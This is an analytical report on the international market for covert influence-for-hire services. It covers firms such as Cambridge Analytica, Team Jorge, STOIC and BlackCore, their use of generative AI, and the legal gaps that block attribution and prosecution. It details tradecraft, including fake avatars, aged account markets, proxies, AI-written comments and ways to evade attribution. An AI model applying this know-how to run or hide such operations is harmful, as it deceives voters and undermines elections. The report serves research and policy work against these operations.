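# Cross-border markets for AI-enabled influence services and the gaps between national laws

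## What is sold, and which countries does a sale involve?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, often while hiding who is behind it. States run these operations with their own staff and also buy them from private firms. Political parties, companies and wealthy individuals buy them too. The client, the firm and the target public are often in different countries. Many of the firms now use generative AI, systems that produce text, images or video on request, to write posts and generate faces.

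Nobody has a reliable count of this trade. The closest is a tally of the covert networks removed by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), those networks have come from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the source of 53, Iran of 41 and China of 14. Every network in the 2026 report used generative AI in some way, if only for a profile picture. The tally is a fair guide to how international the activity is but a poor guide to how much of it is commercial, because it mixes state-run networks with hired ones and omits any that Meta missed. Meta's threat intelligence lead told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that since 2017 the company had identified dozens of firms that sell deceptive campaigns. Anne-Sophie Dhiver is deputy head of Viginum, the French government service that detects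 foreign digital interference. In an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, Dhiver described a growing number of middlemen and private companies selling influence, and sometimes outright interference, online.

### Consultancy, advocacy and covert work

Much of the market is ordinary campaign advice, research and advertising, which political consultancies can lawfully sell in most countries if they and their clients follow the rules on disclosure and spending. It is not unusual for a foreign pollster to help a party choose its slogans.

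A government can also pay a lobbying or public relations firm abroad to argue its case openly. The audience can find out who is paying and discount the message accordingly. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires such a firm to disclose the arrangement in a public register.

Influence-for-hire firms sell operations that use deception, such as fake accounts or false sponsors. Concealment distinguishes their work, since foreign involvement is common to all these services and much lawful campaigning is also aggressive or misleading. Pédech asked Dhiver about associates of Donald Trump who had openly backed far-right candidates in European elections. Dhiver said this was influence rather than interference, and that it fell outside Viginum's remit because people with that much reach do not need artificial amplification.

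The exact line depends on who draws it. Vie publique, the French government's public information site, lists four criteria for foreign digital interference:

- potential harm to the fundamental interests of the nation;
- content that is manifestly inaccurate or misleading;
- artificial or automated distribution, massive and deliberate, or the intention to distribute in that way;
- the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or a foreign non-state entity.

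Meta's rule is broader in one respect, because it bans networks of accounts that use false identities to mislead people about who is behind them, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. Meta calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A hundred fake accounts that share only accurate news articles would break Meta's rule but could well fall outside the French definition. Several of the Russian networks in Meta's report promoted genuine articles from real news outlets to make themselves look credible.

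A single firm may offer all of this. ISD's *Commercial disinformation* describes operators who sell impersonation, harassment and hashtag hijacking alongside legitimate marketing and political communications. *Disinformation for hire*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, found firms billing tens of thousands of dollars for campaigns that also included traditional consulting. An invoice for "social media management" could therefore cover either kind of work, so it makes more sense to sort services than firms.

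### What a covert firm delivers

The basic unit is the avatar, a fake online persona with its own name, picture and posting history. EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project on disinformation, describes software that could coordinate thousands of avatars with synthetic photos and backstories. The software belonged to Team Jorge, an Israeli group that journalists exposed in 2023. Avatars also need working phone numbers, because platforms ask new users for them. Roll Call's *Hired guns of disinformation proliferate online, report finds* (2020) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco concluded that some firms were offering legitimate SIM cards as a service. The researchers valued the equipment visible in photographs of one suspected Russian bot farm in Ukraine at about $10,000.

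Avatars comment, react and join groups to make a message look popular. Firms also build the content that avatars link to. Meta removed one network whose websites posed as local news outlets in Ukraine and the EU. The network was tied to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. Another Russian network planted an article praising a Kremlin envoy on an American site that publishes for a fee, then bought advertisements to promote it. For the monitoring half of the service, the same operators surveyed Americans on whether they viewed the envoy favourably. In Moldova they posed as an invented research institute, asked loaded questions and advertised the answers as statistics.

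Smears are a standard service. In 2019 the security company Recorded Future invented a company and hired one Russian-speaking contractor to build its reputation and another to destroy it. Euronews (2019) reported that the first contractor charged $1,850 and the second $4,200, with single social media posts priced at $8. The second contractor also offered to file false police reports, according to Axios' *Disinformation as a service crosses borders with ease* (2019). Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* reported that launching both campaigns took less than a month. The target was a business rather than an electorate, and the prices predate generative AI, so they don't show what a political client pays today, though the services on offer have changed much less.

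*Research Note* (2026), from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines how BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire firm, builds profiles, amplifies content and reports its results to clients. Clients pay in several ways. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly subscriptions for access to controlled accounts, and deals in which the operator takes a share of the client's gains, for instance from betting against the shares of a company under attack. State-backed clients often pay large sums through obscure transactions or cryptocurrency.

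The firm doesn't have to make any of these things itself. *Disinformation-as-a-Service* (Gouliev, 2026) surveyed more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web, and found engagement, amplification and targeting sold separately. A firm with a client and some working capital can buy these services wherever they are cheapest and combine them.

### One contract, five countries

In a hypothetical sale, a ministry in country A hires an influence-for-hire firm in country B to persuade voters in country E to reject a particular candidate. The firm rents a language model, an AI system that produces text, from a company in country C, and buys ready-made accounts and some freelance work in country D. Then it addresses the voters in E. B is the home state, where the firm is based, and E is the target state. The client could equally be a political party or a company.

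| Country | Who is there | Part in the contract | Evidence they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The client | Sets the aim and pays | The order, the payment, the reports it received |
| B | The firm | Plans and runs the operation | The contract, invoices, lists of avatars, copies of the reports |
| C | The AI company | Rents out the language model | The firm's account and billing details, its prompts, the model's output |
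| D | Account sellers and freelancers | Supply accounts, SIM cards and posts | Sales records and messages from whoever hired them |
| E | Voters and the authorities | Receive the messages | The public posts and websites, and their technical traces |

The social platform, which holds records of logins and advertising payments, may be in C or in a sixth country. Real cases are at least this scattered. In the operation against the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the French municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum found images from Google's Gemini model, a website on a Swedish server address, threatening messages from a British phone number and a TikTok account located in Israel.

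Only the parties in A and B hold evidence that connects the client to the avatars, and both have strong reasons not to share it. The AI company in C can see what the firm asked for and which card paid, but the card belongs to the firm and doesn't identify the client. If the firm runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines, the company has no record. The workers in D may not know what they are part of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described Russian operators' use of unwitting freelance social media managers. Investigators in E have plenty of content but little evidence of where it came from.

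Inside evidence sometimes emerges through leaks or undercover reporting. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* drew on 1,431 leaked pages from a Russian influence organisation, with strategic plans, staff biographies, accounts and operational reports from 2024. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how reporters posing as prospective clients identified the leader of Team Jorge, although he gave them a false name and contact numbers in Indonesia, Ukraine, the United States and Israel. Both routes depend on luck or months of work, and no authority in E can count on either.

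### Why naming the firm does not name the client

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who ran an operation and who paid for it. The two findings rest on separate evidence. Investigators normally start by using public traces to group accounts and websites into one operation. They then look for signs of where the operators are located, and only after that try to identify a company or a client.

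Viginum's confidence in the French case fell at each of these steps. It was highly confident that four of the websites belonged together, because they shared a server address and image metadata and had been registered at close dates. Hebrew characters in file names and accounts located in Israel suggested that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved. Viginum considered an Israeli company, BlackCore, the probable source, but could not determine with enough confidence which company had done what. It found nothing that established who the clients were. Dhiver told Pédech that Viginum could not identify a sponsor through open-source methods, which use only publicly available material.

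This is to be expected, given how the contract works. Public traces come from doing the work, such as registering a site, uploading an image or logging in to an account. The client only talks to the seller and pays, neither of which involves a platform.

Motive is weak evidence of who ordered a campaign. Deccan Herald reported that contractors have sometimes responded to exposure by insisting that the client knew nothing about the campaign, or that they ran it in the hope of attracting new work. That excuse is convenient but could be true, and an investigator who knows only that a campaign helped the ministry in A cannot rule it out. Firms also work for more than one customer. Meta found that a single contractor had worked both for Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, and for a separate network belonging to ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation founded by the Moscow city government.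 Identifying that contractor would not show which customer had ordered a given post.

Even the trail to the firm can be false. Arroyo and colleagues describe residential proxies, which route an operator's traffic through the home internet connections of people in other countries. This can make an operation appear to come from a state that was not involved.

### Whose law applies, and who can enforce it

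International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its own law to someone's conduct. The simplest is territory, which lets each of the five countries regulate conduct on its own soil, so B can outlaw the firm's fake accounts and D can punish the people who sell them. B may also hold its citizens and companies to its law when they work abroad, on the ground of nationality.

E needs another basis for jurisdiction, because the people who ran the operation never went there. One option is the campaign's effects in E. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas, since the deaths had occurred aboard a Turkish vessel. By the same reasoning, E can claim authority over a campaign planned in B and read by voters in E. The other option is the protective principle,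 which covers acts against a state's vital interests, wherever they take place and whoever commits them. The textbook examples are espionage and counterfeiting currency. It is debatable whether a smear campaign against a mayoral candidate is grave enough to qualify, though the French criterion of harm to the nation's fundamental interests rests on a similar idea.

So on paper E has a good claim to apply its law, but enforcing it is harder. The *Lotus* judgment also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Police from E cannot search the firm's office in B or question a freelancer in D on their own authority. They have to request help from those countries, and whether they get it often depends on whether the conduct is a crime there too. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens. If the client is a ministry, A would have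 to investigate itself, and state immunity will usually protect the ministry from E's courts. Arroyo and colleagues note that when the network infrastructure spans several countries, investigators must also coordinate across legal frameworks that are not always compatible.

France ran into this problem. It had several suspected offences to investigate, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland* listed as foreign espionage, election fraud by means of false news, and online advocacy of terrorism. But the French government had to ask Israel for help to learn who had commissioned the campaign, according to TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*.

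A jurisdictional gap is a part of an operation that no country involved has both the legal power and the practical ability to act on. Suppose B can reach the firm but has no law against deceiving foreign voters, while E has a law but cannot reach the firm. There is then a gap, even though E has legislated thoroughly.

### Laws that require disclosure and laws that forbid conduct

The kind of law a country has also matters. A disclosure law allows the work but requires those who do it to say whom they do it for. Under a foreign-agent register, for example, the offence is failing to register or registering falsely. A prohibition bans the conduct even if it is disclosed, as with espionage or foreign donations to a campaign.

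These laws require different proof. To enforce a register against the firm in B, a prosecutor must show that the firm was acting for the ministry in A, but need not show that any post was false. The evidence in E, however, does not reveal the link between A and B. Under a ban on impersonation or on false election news, a prosecutor can prove the conduct without learning who paid, but still needs a defendant who can be brought to court.

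Registers are also weak against covert firms, which sell concealment and, unlike lobbying companies, would destroy their product by registering. Against such firms, a register is mainly useful for adding a charge of failing to register once investigators have found the client by other means.

Some contracts may fall outside both kinds of law. Axios argued in 2019 that no American law would prevent a political campaign from hiring a commercial disinformation service. A foreign-agent register would not usually cover that contract either, because the client is not foreign.

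## How did influence-for-hire firms work before generative AI?

Firms were offering covert services to American campaigns by 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. Most public knowledge of the early trade comes from five of them, one British and four Israeli. They had clients or targets on every inhabited continent except Australia, and at least two of them did business with each other.

### SCL and Cambridge Analytica

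SCL Elections was a British political consultancy whose group traded mostly as Cambridge Analytica. Its American work is unusually well documented because Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the company's computers. The ICO used evidence from 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to piece together how the company had profiled voters, and described its findings in its closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

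The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University who ran a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used people's Facebook likes to predict their personality traits. In June 2014 his company signed a contract to sell data to SCL, which was interested in American voters. The two companies matched people by name, birth date and location to voter files and consumer data that SCL already held, and identified about 30 million registered voters. SCL then used machine learning to score each person on partisanship and other traits, and to find clusters of similar people for campaigns to target with advertising. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, built campaign software for SCL and placed Facebook advertisements for its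 clients.

Although this was a privacy scandal, the technology was ordinary, and SCL relied mainly on free, widely used software libraries. SCL claimed in its marketing material to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions, and the ICO expected them to be much less accurate for people outside the training data. The ICO could not determine whether Kogan's data was used in any specific part of a campaign.

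The company has kept its reputation despite these findings. Andrzejewski (2023), in *Team Jorge*, still credited it with contributing to the Brexit vote. The ICO had concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the data SCL received covered American voters. The company's referendum work appears to have been only a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, an anti-EU party.

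The press and whistleblowers, including former employee Christopher Wylie, turned the affair into a scandal in 2018. The legal case that followed was much narrower and concerned a request by David Carroll, an American academic, for the data SCL held on him. The ICO issued an enforcement notice ordering SCL Elections to deal with the request properly, according to an ICO progress report. The company did not comply, and the ICO successfully prosecuted it. The fine was £18,000, according to the ICO's closing letter. Facebook paid £500,000. Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

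The prosecution worked because SCL was in Britain and British data law gave Carroll rights against it, though he lived in the United States. It did not depend on whether anyone had misled a voter. Even so, Britain's legal reach over SCL was fragile. The ICO found that the company had drawn up plans to move its data offshore to escape scrutiny, but ceased trading before it could carry them out.

### Psy-Group

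Cambridge Analytica mainly sold targeted advertising, while Psy-Group sold fake personas and private intelligence. According to Calcalist's *Psy-Group CEO Touted Company's Ability to "Change Public Discourse"*, Psy-Group started in Israel in 2014 as Invop Ltd., and its owners held it through companies in Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands. Its chief executive, Royi Burstien, was a former lieutenant colonel in the Israeli army.

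In 2016 Psy-Group pitched a plan called Project Rome to Rick Gates, Donald Trump's deputy campaign manager. *Top Trump aide sought Israeli help in online manipulation during 2016 election*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, puts the price at $3 million. For that price, Psy-Group would create fake profiles to sway 5,000 delegates to the Republican convention and to gather intelligence on Trump's rivals. An extract from a journalistic investigation on Election Law Blog cites a US Senate report that describes a separate offer of intelligence on ten targets associated with Hillary Clinton for about $250,000. These are asking prices and don't show that either offer led to a sale.

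The firm also worked against pro-Palestinian activists in the United States, as described in *How a Private Israeli Intelligence Firm Spied on Pro-Palestinian Activists*, an investigation reposted by the Middle East Forum. One of them, Hatem Bazian, went to the Berkeley police about hostile fliers. The fliers particularly worried him because he had not publicised his address. He said the officers told him they could do nothing. It is unclear who left the fliers.

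The FBI investigated whether a foreign party had offered to pay for Psy-Group's services to the Trump campaign. The investigation led to no indictments, but according to Election Law Blog's extract, it brought down the firm, which was already in financial trouble. Calcalist instead reports that Psy-Group laid off its employees in February 2018, blaming two failed business ventures. Most of the employees sued over unpaid wages, and a court then ordered the company's liquidation.

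Psy-Group's home state, Israel, requires private firms to have a licence to export intelligence knowledge and services, and that law might have applied. But the Defence Ministry said it had never considered itself responsible for regulating Psy-Group, according to Kingsmen International Group's *Israel ducks blame for firm with ex-intel officers* (2020), a reposted news report.

Burstien and Arnon Epstein, a former Psy-Group employee, soon set up another company, called Athiri at first and Percepto International from 2021. Forbidden Stories notes that investigators had cleared Burstien, so nothing barred him from the business. According to Election Law Blog, the new firm's early successes included a smear campaign against the International Committee of the Red Cross.

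### Archimedes Group

Archimedes Group, a consulting and lobbying firm in Tel Aviv, boasted that it could "change reality", according to CKPGToday's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections* (2019). Facebook published detailed figures on the firm's activity but nothing about its clients.

Gleicher (2019) announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* that Facebook had removed 265 accounts, Pages, groups and events. The main targets were Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia, with some activity in Latin America and Southeast Asia. The firm behind them used fake accounts to run Pages that posed as local people and news organisations, criticised politicians and published supposed leaks. One sample post told Martin Fayulu, the runner-up in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's presidential election, to admit defeat. That country was not on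 Facebook's list of main targets, so the list understates the firm's reach.

The Archimedes network had only 65 Facebook accounts, but its Pages had about 2.8 million followers. Some of those followers may have come from advertising. The operators spent around $812,000 on Facebook ads between December 2012 and April 2019, paying in Brazilian reals, Israeli shekels and US dollars. The ads were one cost of the work, and what Archimedes charged can't be inferred from it.

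Local journalists tried to identify the clients from the content. After Facebook closed eleven Pages aimed at Tunisia, Inkyfada's *Who Profits from the Tunisian Facebook Pages Linked to Israel?* (2019) examined nearly everything the Pages had posted. One candidate stood out as the apparent beneficiary, but this does not establish who paid.

Facebook banned Archimedes and all its subsidiaries and sent a cease-and-desist letter. No prosecution appears to have followed in Israel or in any of the target states. Archimedes was not unusual in its scale. Nine months after the ban, Facebook removed more than 1,700 assets linked to two Egyptian marketing firms, according to DFRLab's *Facebook shuts down Egyptian disinformation network, bans two marketing companies* (2020).

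### Team Jorge and AIMS

Tal Hanan, the Israeli who led Team Jorge, hid his name even from business partners. In May 2015 Nix emailed colleagues at Cambridge Analytica asking for the surname and company of "Jorge", whom he knew as a contact for Israeli covert work. Former Cambridge Analytica employees described Israeli hackers arriving at the office with USB drives that appeared to contain politicians' private emails.

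In 2022 Hanan quoted about €6 million to the undercover reporters who later exposed him. They were posing as agents of an African leader who wanted to postpone or cancel an election. Andrzejewski also obtained a brochure that Hanan had sent to Cambridge Analytica in 2015. It listed an eight-week opening phase at $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel. The two figures cover different work, so we can't tell from them whether prices had risen.

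Hanan ran his avatars with software called AIMS, which held more than 30,000 of them in 2022. Many had accounts on several services. An avatar with an Amazon account and a posting history on Facebook looks more like a real person than a new Twitter profile does. Hanan claimed to have used an avatar to send sex toys to the home of a client's political rival, so that the rival's wife would suspect an affair. An associate said one operator could handle 300 profiles. If so, about a hundred people could have run them all.

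AIMS could also generate text before ChatGPT was available. The user entered keywords and chose a positive, negative or neutral tone. In a demonstration, it produced ten tweets attacking Chad's government in twelve seconds. The English was clumsy, and one tweet complained about the "president of Chad brother Déby", which was little more than the keywords in a row.

The journalists verified part of the service by having Hanan's avatars spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on the internet, had died. They traced the accounts that pushed the rumour's hashtag, found others under the same control, and linked them to about 20 campaigns on almost every continent. One campaign defended a former Mexican official wanted on charges that included torture, and another attacked a British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over false negative Covid tests. The journalists couldn't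 identify the client behind many of the campaigns.

Hanan also showed the reporters the inside of Telegram and Gmail accounts belonging to African officials. He sent messages from a hacked Telegram account and then deleted them, but forgot to delete the recipient's copies. The reporters found one of the recipients and confirmed that the intrusion was real. It took place shortly before Kenya's 2022 presidential election, and the victims were close to William Ruto, who won. There is no definitive proof that Team Jorge tried to manipulate the result. Hanan's boast of 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, is even harder to check. He denied any wrongdoing.

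The first person to suffer consequences was Rachid M'Barki, a presenter on the French channel BFM TV. Hanan had shown the reporters a BFM TV clip about the harm that sanctions on Russia were doing to Monaco's yacht builders, and claimed to have placed it. The channel suspended M'Barki, who said he had followed the instructions of a lobbyist, Jean-Pierre Duthion. Both men denied that M'Barki had taken money. Duthion would not name the client, and said such deals pass through intermediaries who don't know who the final client is. If so, a prosecutor could question everyone involved in the broadcast and still not learn who ordered it.

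### STOIC

STOIC, a political marketing firm founded in Tel Aviv in 2017, used a commercial language model for much of its writing. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reported that the firm had used OpenAI's models to write web articles and comments and to invent personas based on age, gender and location. The operation targeted audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel, then briefly India, and seemed to be preparing to target Ghana. Most of its campaigns concerned the war in Gaza.

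Apart from the writing, STOIC worked much as its predecessors had. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) says Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one group. Automated systems had disabled many of the accounts before the investigation began, and STOIC kept replacing them, probably with accounts from account farms. It also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Its operators used North American proxies to hide their location, but they gave several accounts the same profile picture, and those accounts sometimes replied to the same post.

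Automated writing had improved, but the operation still drew little attention from real people. About 500 accounts followed the Facebook Pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog, counted more than 40,000 followers when it included X, but many of them may have been bots. The YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had one video, with no views.

STOIC's client was identified sooner than most. A week after OpenAI and Meta named the firm, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and allocated about $2 million to it. The report, carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), relied on documents and four current and former ministry officials. This evidence is strong because it came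 from inside the ministry, though the ministry denied any involvement in the campaign and any connection to STOIC.

It doesn't cover everything STOIC did, though. OpenAI also found posts praising Israel's Histadrut trade union federation and others attacking India's ruling party. The same accounts sometimes switched between these topics. Another client may have paid for those posts.

Meta banned STOIC and sent a cease-and-desist letter, as it had with Archimedes five years earlier. OpenAI closed the firm's accounts.

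### Exposure, closure and new names

| Firm | Evidence of who paid | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL / Cambridge Analytica | Contracts, invoices and emails in the regulator's hands | Whistleblowers, press, ICO | Closure, a fine, a director's ban |
| Psy-Group | Proposals and internal emails | Press, FBI, US Senate | No indictments, liquidation, a successor firm |
| Archimedes Group | None made public | Facebook | Platform ban |
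| Team Jorge | Little beyond the firm's own claims | Undercover journalists | Publicity, a presenter's suspension |
| STOIC | Officials and documents | Researchers, OpenAI, Meta, press | Platform bans |

These cases support the common claim that such firms are exposed and banned but rarely convicted. The only conviction among them was SCL's, for ignoring a data-protection order. A criminal case over a foreign influence operation was possible, since American prosecutors had charged Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2018. But that operation targeted the United States, while Archimedes had worked mainly in African countries with far less power to pursue a firm in Tel Aviv.

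Insolvency is a weaker pattern because it ended only two of the five firms, and Psy-Group's money troubles had begun before the FBI took an interest. It also did little to stop the people involved. An influence firm has few assets that a liquidator can sell or a platform can permanently remove, because its value lies in its staff's skills and contacts, and it can buy new accounts.

The evidence that staff return under new company names is strong for Psy-Group but weak for the other firms. Hanan did not need a new company to continue his work. He pitched an avatar system to Cambridge Analytica in 2017 and was still selling one in 2022, four years after Cambridge Analytica collapsed.

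All five cases are public because somebody caught the firm, so they can't show how often firms escape notice. They may also exaggerate Israel's share of the market. A Meta official told Canadian parliamentarians in 2024 that many such firms were in Russia and other countries, including Western ones (further testimony, openparliament.ca).

### How large was the trade?

*Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021), from the University of Oxford, was the best attempt before 2025 to count the countries where governments or political parties had used private firms to manipulate opinion online. Oxford's yearly surveys found 9 such countries in 2017, 21 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 48 in 2020. They also identified more than 65 firms active since 2018 and almost $60 million spent on contracts with private firms since 2009.

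The researchers searched news reports for terms such as "troll" and "fake account", discarded unreliable outlets, wrote country case studies and had experts check them. Their count therefore depends on what journalists had found. For 35 countries, including India, Brazil and the Philippines, they relied on reporting in English. Some of the jump from 25 to 48 may reflect better reporting, especially as Facebook and Twitter had begun to publish their removals. The survey also leaves out work for companies or wealthy individuals. It does not separate domestic contracts from foreign ones, so it does not show how much of the trade crosses borders.

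The spending figure is almost certainly far too low, as Bradshaw and colleagues themselves suspected. It works out to about $5 million a year worldwide. Hanan quoted more than that for one election, and the reported budget for STOIC's campaign was two-fifths of that amount.

Meta's figures come from its own investigations, not press reports. By the end of 2022 it had removed more than 200 covert networks from 68 countries, according to The Record, though these included state-run networks. Gleicher told reporters in 2021 that there was "steady growth" in companies selling deception for hire, CyberScoop reported. In the first quarter of 2023, half of the influence operations in Meta's report had links to private entities, according to The Debrief, but Meta (2023) removed only six networks that quarter, too few to give a reliable share. One of the private entities was Predictvia, which advertised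 itself as fighting misinformation.

Meta's total of "dozens" of firms since 2017 is probably the most reliable figure available, but it covers only firms that ran fake accounts on Meta's services. Psy-Group's intelligence gathering, Hanan's hacking of Telegram accounts and the item on French television would not have counted towards it.

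## How does an influence firm use AI on a contract?

BlackCore is the best-documented example of an influence-for-hire firm working with generative AI. Viginum's technical report of 11 June 2026 covers the operation against La France Insoumise (LFI) before the French municipal elections of 15 and 22 March, and the Citizen Lab's note of September covers the firm's work in Angola. Viginum uses the name Rokh Solis for the recurring collection of accounts, websites and techniques used in the French operation. The English summary, published as the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, calls this collection an "information manipulation set". Viginum considers BlackCore the probable operator.

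### Four websites and two invented movements

The operation's four main websites were registered between 9 and 19 February 2026, three to five weeks before the first round of voting. Two attacked Sébastien Delogu, LFI's candidate for mayor of Marseille. One posed as the blog of a former colleague who accused him of rape, and the other displayed a letter in which he supposedly offered revealing photographs of himself for sale in aid of Gaza. A third site smeared François Piquemal, the candidate in Toulouse. Two Facebook pages targeted David Guiraud, in Roubaix. One page listed an email address that implied a matching website, but Viginum never found one.

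The fourth site presented "L'Alternative 2026" as a citizens' initiative to help Muslims choose a candidate, and listed 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI, as sympathetic to its programme. The operators then used Facebook pages in the name of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved Islamist group, to welcome the initiative, and an invented Catholic nationalist movement on TikTok to warn against it. Viginum thinks the aim was probably to provoke reactions online and draw real people into the dispute.

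AI made some of the material. Google's Gemini produced the logo and illustrations for L'Alternative 2026 and at least one image for the fake blog. Viginum could tell because an image's filename still contained the generator's label. Many of the avatars had AI-generated faces. Viginum also concluded that a language model had written comments for the accounts that promoted the operation's pages, though it did not identify the model.

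Other parts needed people or money. Viginum found photographs of flyers with a QR code leading to the fake blog, and matched the photographs to five places in Marseille. One video showed a man holding up the invented Catholic movement's flag outside the Sorbonne in Paris. In another, a woman played the supposed rape victim with her back to the camera and her voice disguised. The operators paid a press-release service to place an article about L'Alternative 2026 on several legitimate sites, including the Associated Press's.

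### How the accounts gave themselves away

The operation used the fake accounts in two main ways. One set of 138 left 338 comments on three of its Facebook pages, which made the pages look busy. Another set of at least 39 shared the material in Facebook groups where French users discussed politics. Most of those groups had nothing to do with the three candidates, and the accounts had joined many of them in September 2025, about five months before the websites existed. Twenty-three accounts joined the same right-wing group on a single day.

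Viginum relied heavily on timing to connect the accounts. Under one video attacking Delogu, nine of the 18 comments still visible appeared at 12:40 on 21 February. Just after midnight on 6 March, 21 accounts posted the same link under a post on Piquemal's official page. The blog's account on X had 416 followers, of whom 403 dated from the same day. Three days after Viginum's first check, the account had 13 followers.

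Using a language model to vary the wording of comments does not hide that they all arrive in the same minute. Meta says its detection therefore relies on behaviour and technical traces, and works however convincing the text is. BlackCore's case supports that, but it may be a biased sample, because an operator who spaced the comments out would have been harder to find.

Most of the X accounts that Viginum listed were created between 2012 and 2015, long before the operation, and took French names in 2025. Their earliest and latest posts were often in different languages. There is a market for old accounts like these. Meta's 2026 report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes someone was storing them to sell or use once they had aged. It treated them as a fraud case and did not link them to BlackCore.

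The operation reached few people. Viginum found only five shares of the L'Alternative 2026 site on social media. A Facebook page that impersonated a child-protection charity published three posts about a supposed criminal investigation into Piquemal, which received no reactions. The largest asset was the Catholic movement's TikTok account, with 112,500 followers, but it had previously posted anti-Muslim videos in English, apparently under the name "Ireland Real News", so those followers can't be assumed to be a French audience. Le Monde exposed part of the operation on 9 March, six days before the first round, and most of the central avatars soon disappeared.

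### The same tools in Scotland and New York

On 11 June, Viginum said it also suspected BlackCore of meddling in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). The evidence for these cases varies widely.

In Scotland, Viginum counted at least 256 accounts that posted 1,400 comments on X in four waves between 6 January and 8 May 2026. They left 652 under posts by John Swinney, the First Minister, 338 under posts by his Scottish National Party and 112 under posts by the official First Minister account. The accounts averaged fewer than six comments each over four months, a modest effort for a national election.

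Shared servers and an invented charity indirectly link BlackCore to the accounts that commented under Swinney's posts. BlackCore kept a web page for client proposals on a server that also hosted pages under two other names, Electric Marinade and Omri Systems. Those pages appeared to be control panels for amplification tools. Electric Marinade shared a mail server with only two other web domains, one of which belonged to Sadaqah Palestine, the invented charity for Palestinians. The same accounts that commented on the charity's posts later appeared under Swinney's.

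The shared servers are good evidence that the charity belonged to the same operators. The accounts are weaker evidence for Scotland, because they mostly promoted posts about lifestyle and cryptocurrency. They could belong to a supplier that sells comments to anyone, in which case BlackCore and another customer might both have used them.

The evidence from New York is even weaker. Two of the accounts later used in France shared posts in October 2025 from the page of Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor, and a handful joined local New York Facebook groups. This shows that the avatars were present in the city's online discussions before the election, but it hardly amounts to a campaign.

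The charity also led Viginum to the freelancers. Someone had apparently ordered its logo on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, and had left public reviews for other jobs there. One job was for AI-generated videos that seemed meant for viewers in Togo or Gabon. Another was for the website of a company in Israel, and that site was hosted at the same internet addresses as BlackCore's. The shared hosting is weak evidence on its own, since hosting services often put many unrelated customers at one address.

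The video order shows that a firm doesn't need to run the AI itself. If a freelancer generates the video, the freelancer is the AI company's customer. The AI company's records would lead to that freelancer, who is two steps away from the client and may know only a Fiverr username.

### A training course for Angolan officials

In the Angolan case, unlike the others, there is evidence of a client. One of BlackCore's web pages referred to training for the Angolan government in February 2026, so Viginum supposed that the firm had dealt directly with the government. The Citizen Lab identified a training programme for government employees that included a supervised influence operation. Its detailed findings appear in *Fakes, Bots and "Correct" Comments* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the note.

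The course began on 19 January 2026 and ran for more than 14 weeks, until at least late April, which is consistent with the February date on BlackCore's page. BlackCore taught storytelling, copywriting, online traffic management and the use of social media, and the students launched real campaigns and reviewed the results. If Viginum is right about France, the firm was teaching in Angola while it attacked candidates in Marseille and Toulouse.

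An invented news page on Facebook, Agita News, was central to the programme. Avatars, some with faces that the Citizen Lab thought were probably AI-generated, shared its posts in Facebook groups. A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" recorded each post's date and link, the groups that should receive it and the persona responsible. The Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that two of the five personas listed there were fake. One post approached 200,000 views. Some deceptive posts drew about 20,000 reactions, and a few later came close to 50,000. These figures are far higher than in France, but it isn't clear how many of the views and reactions came from real Angolans.

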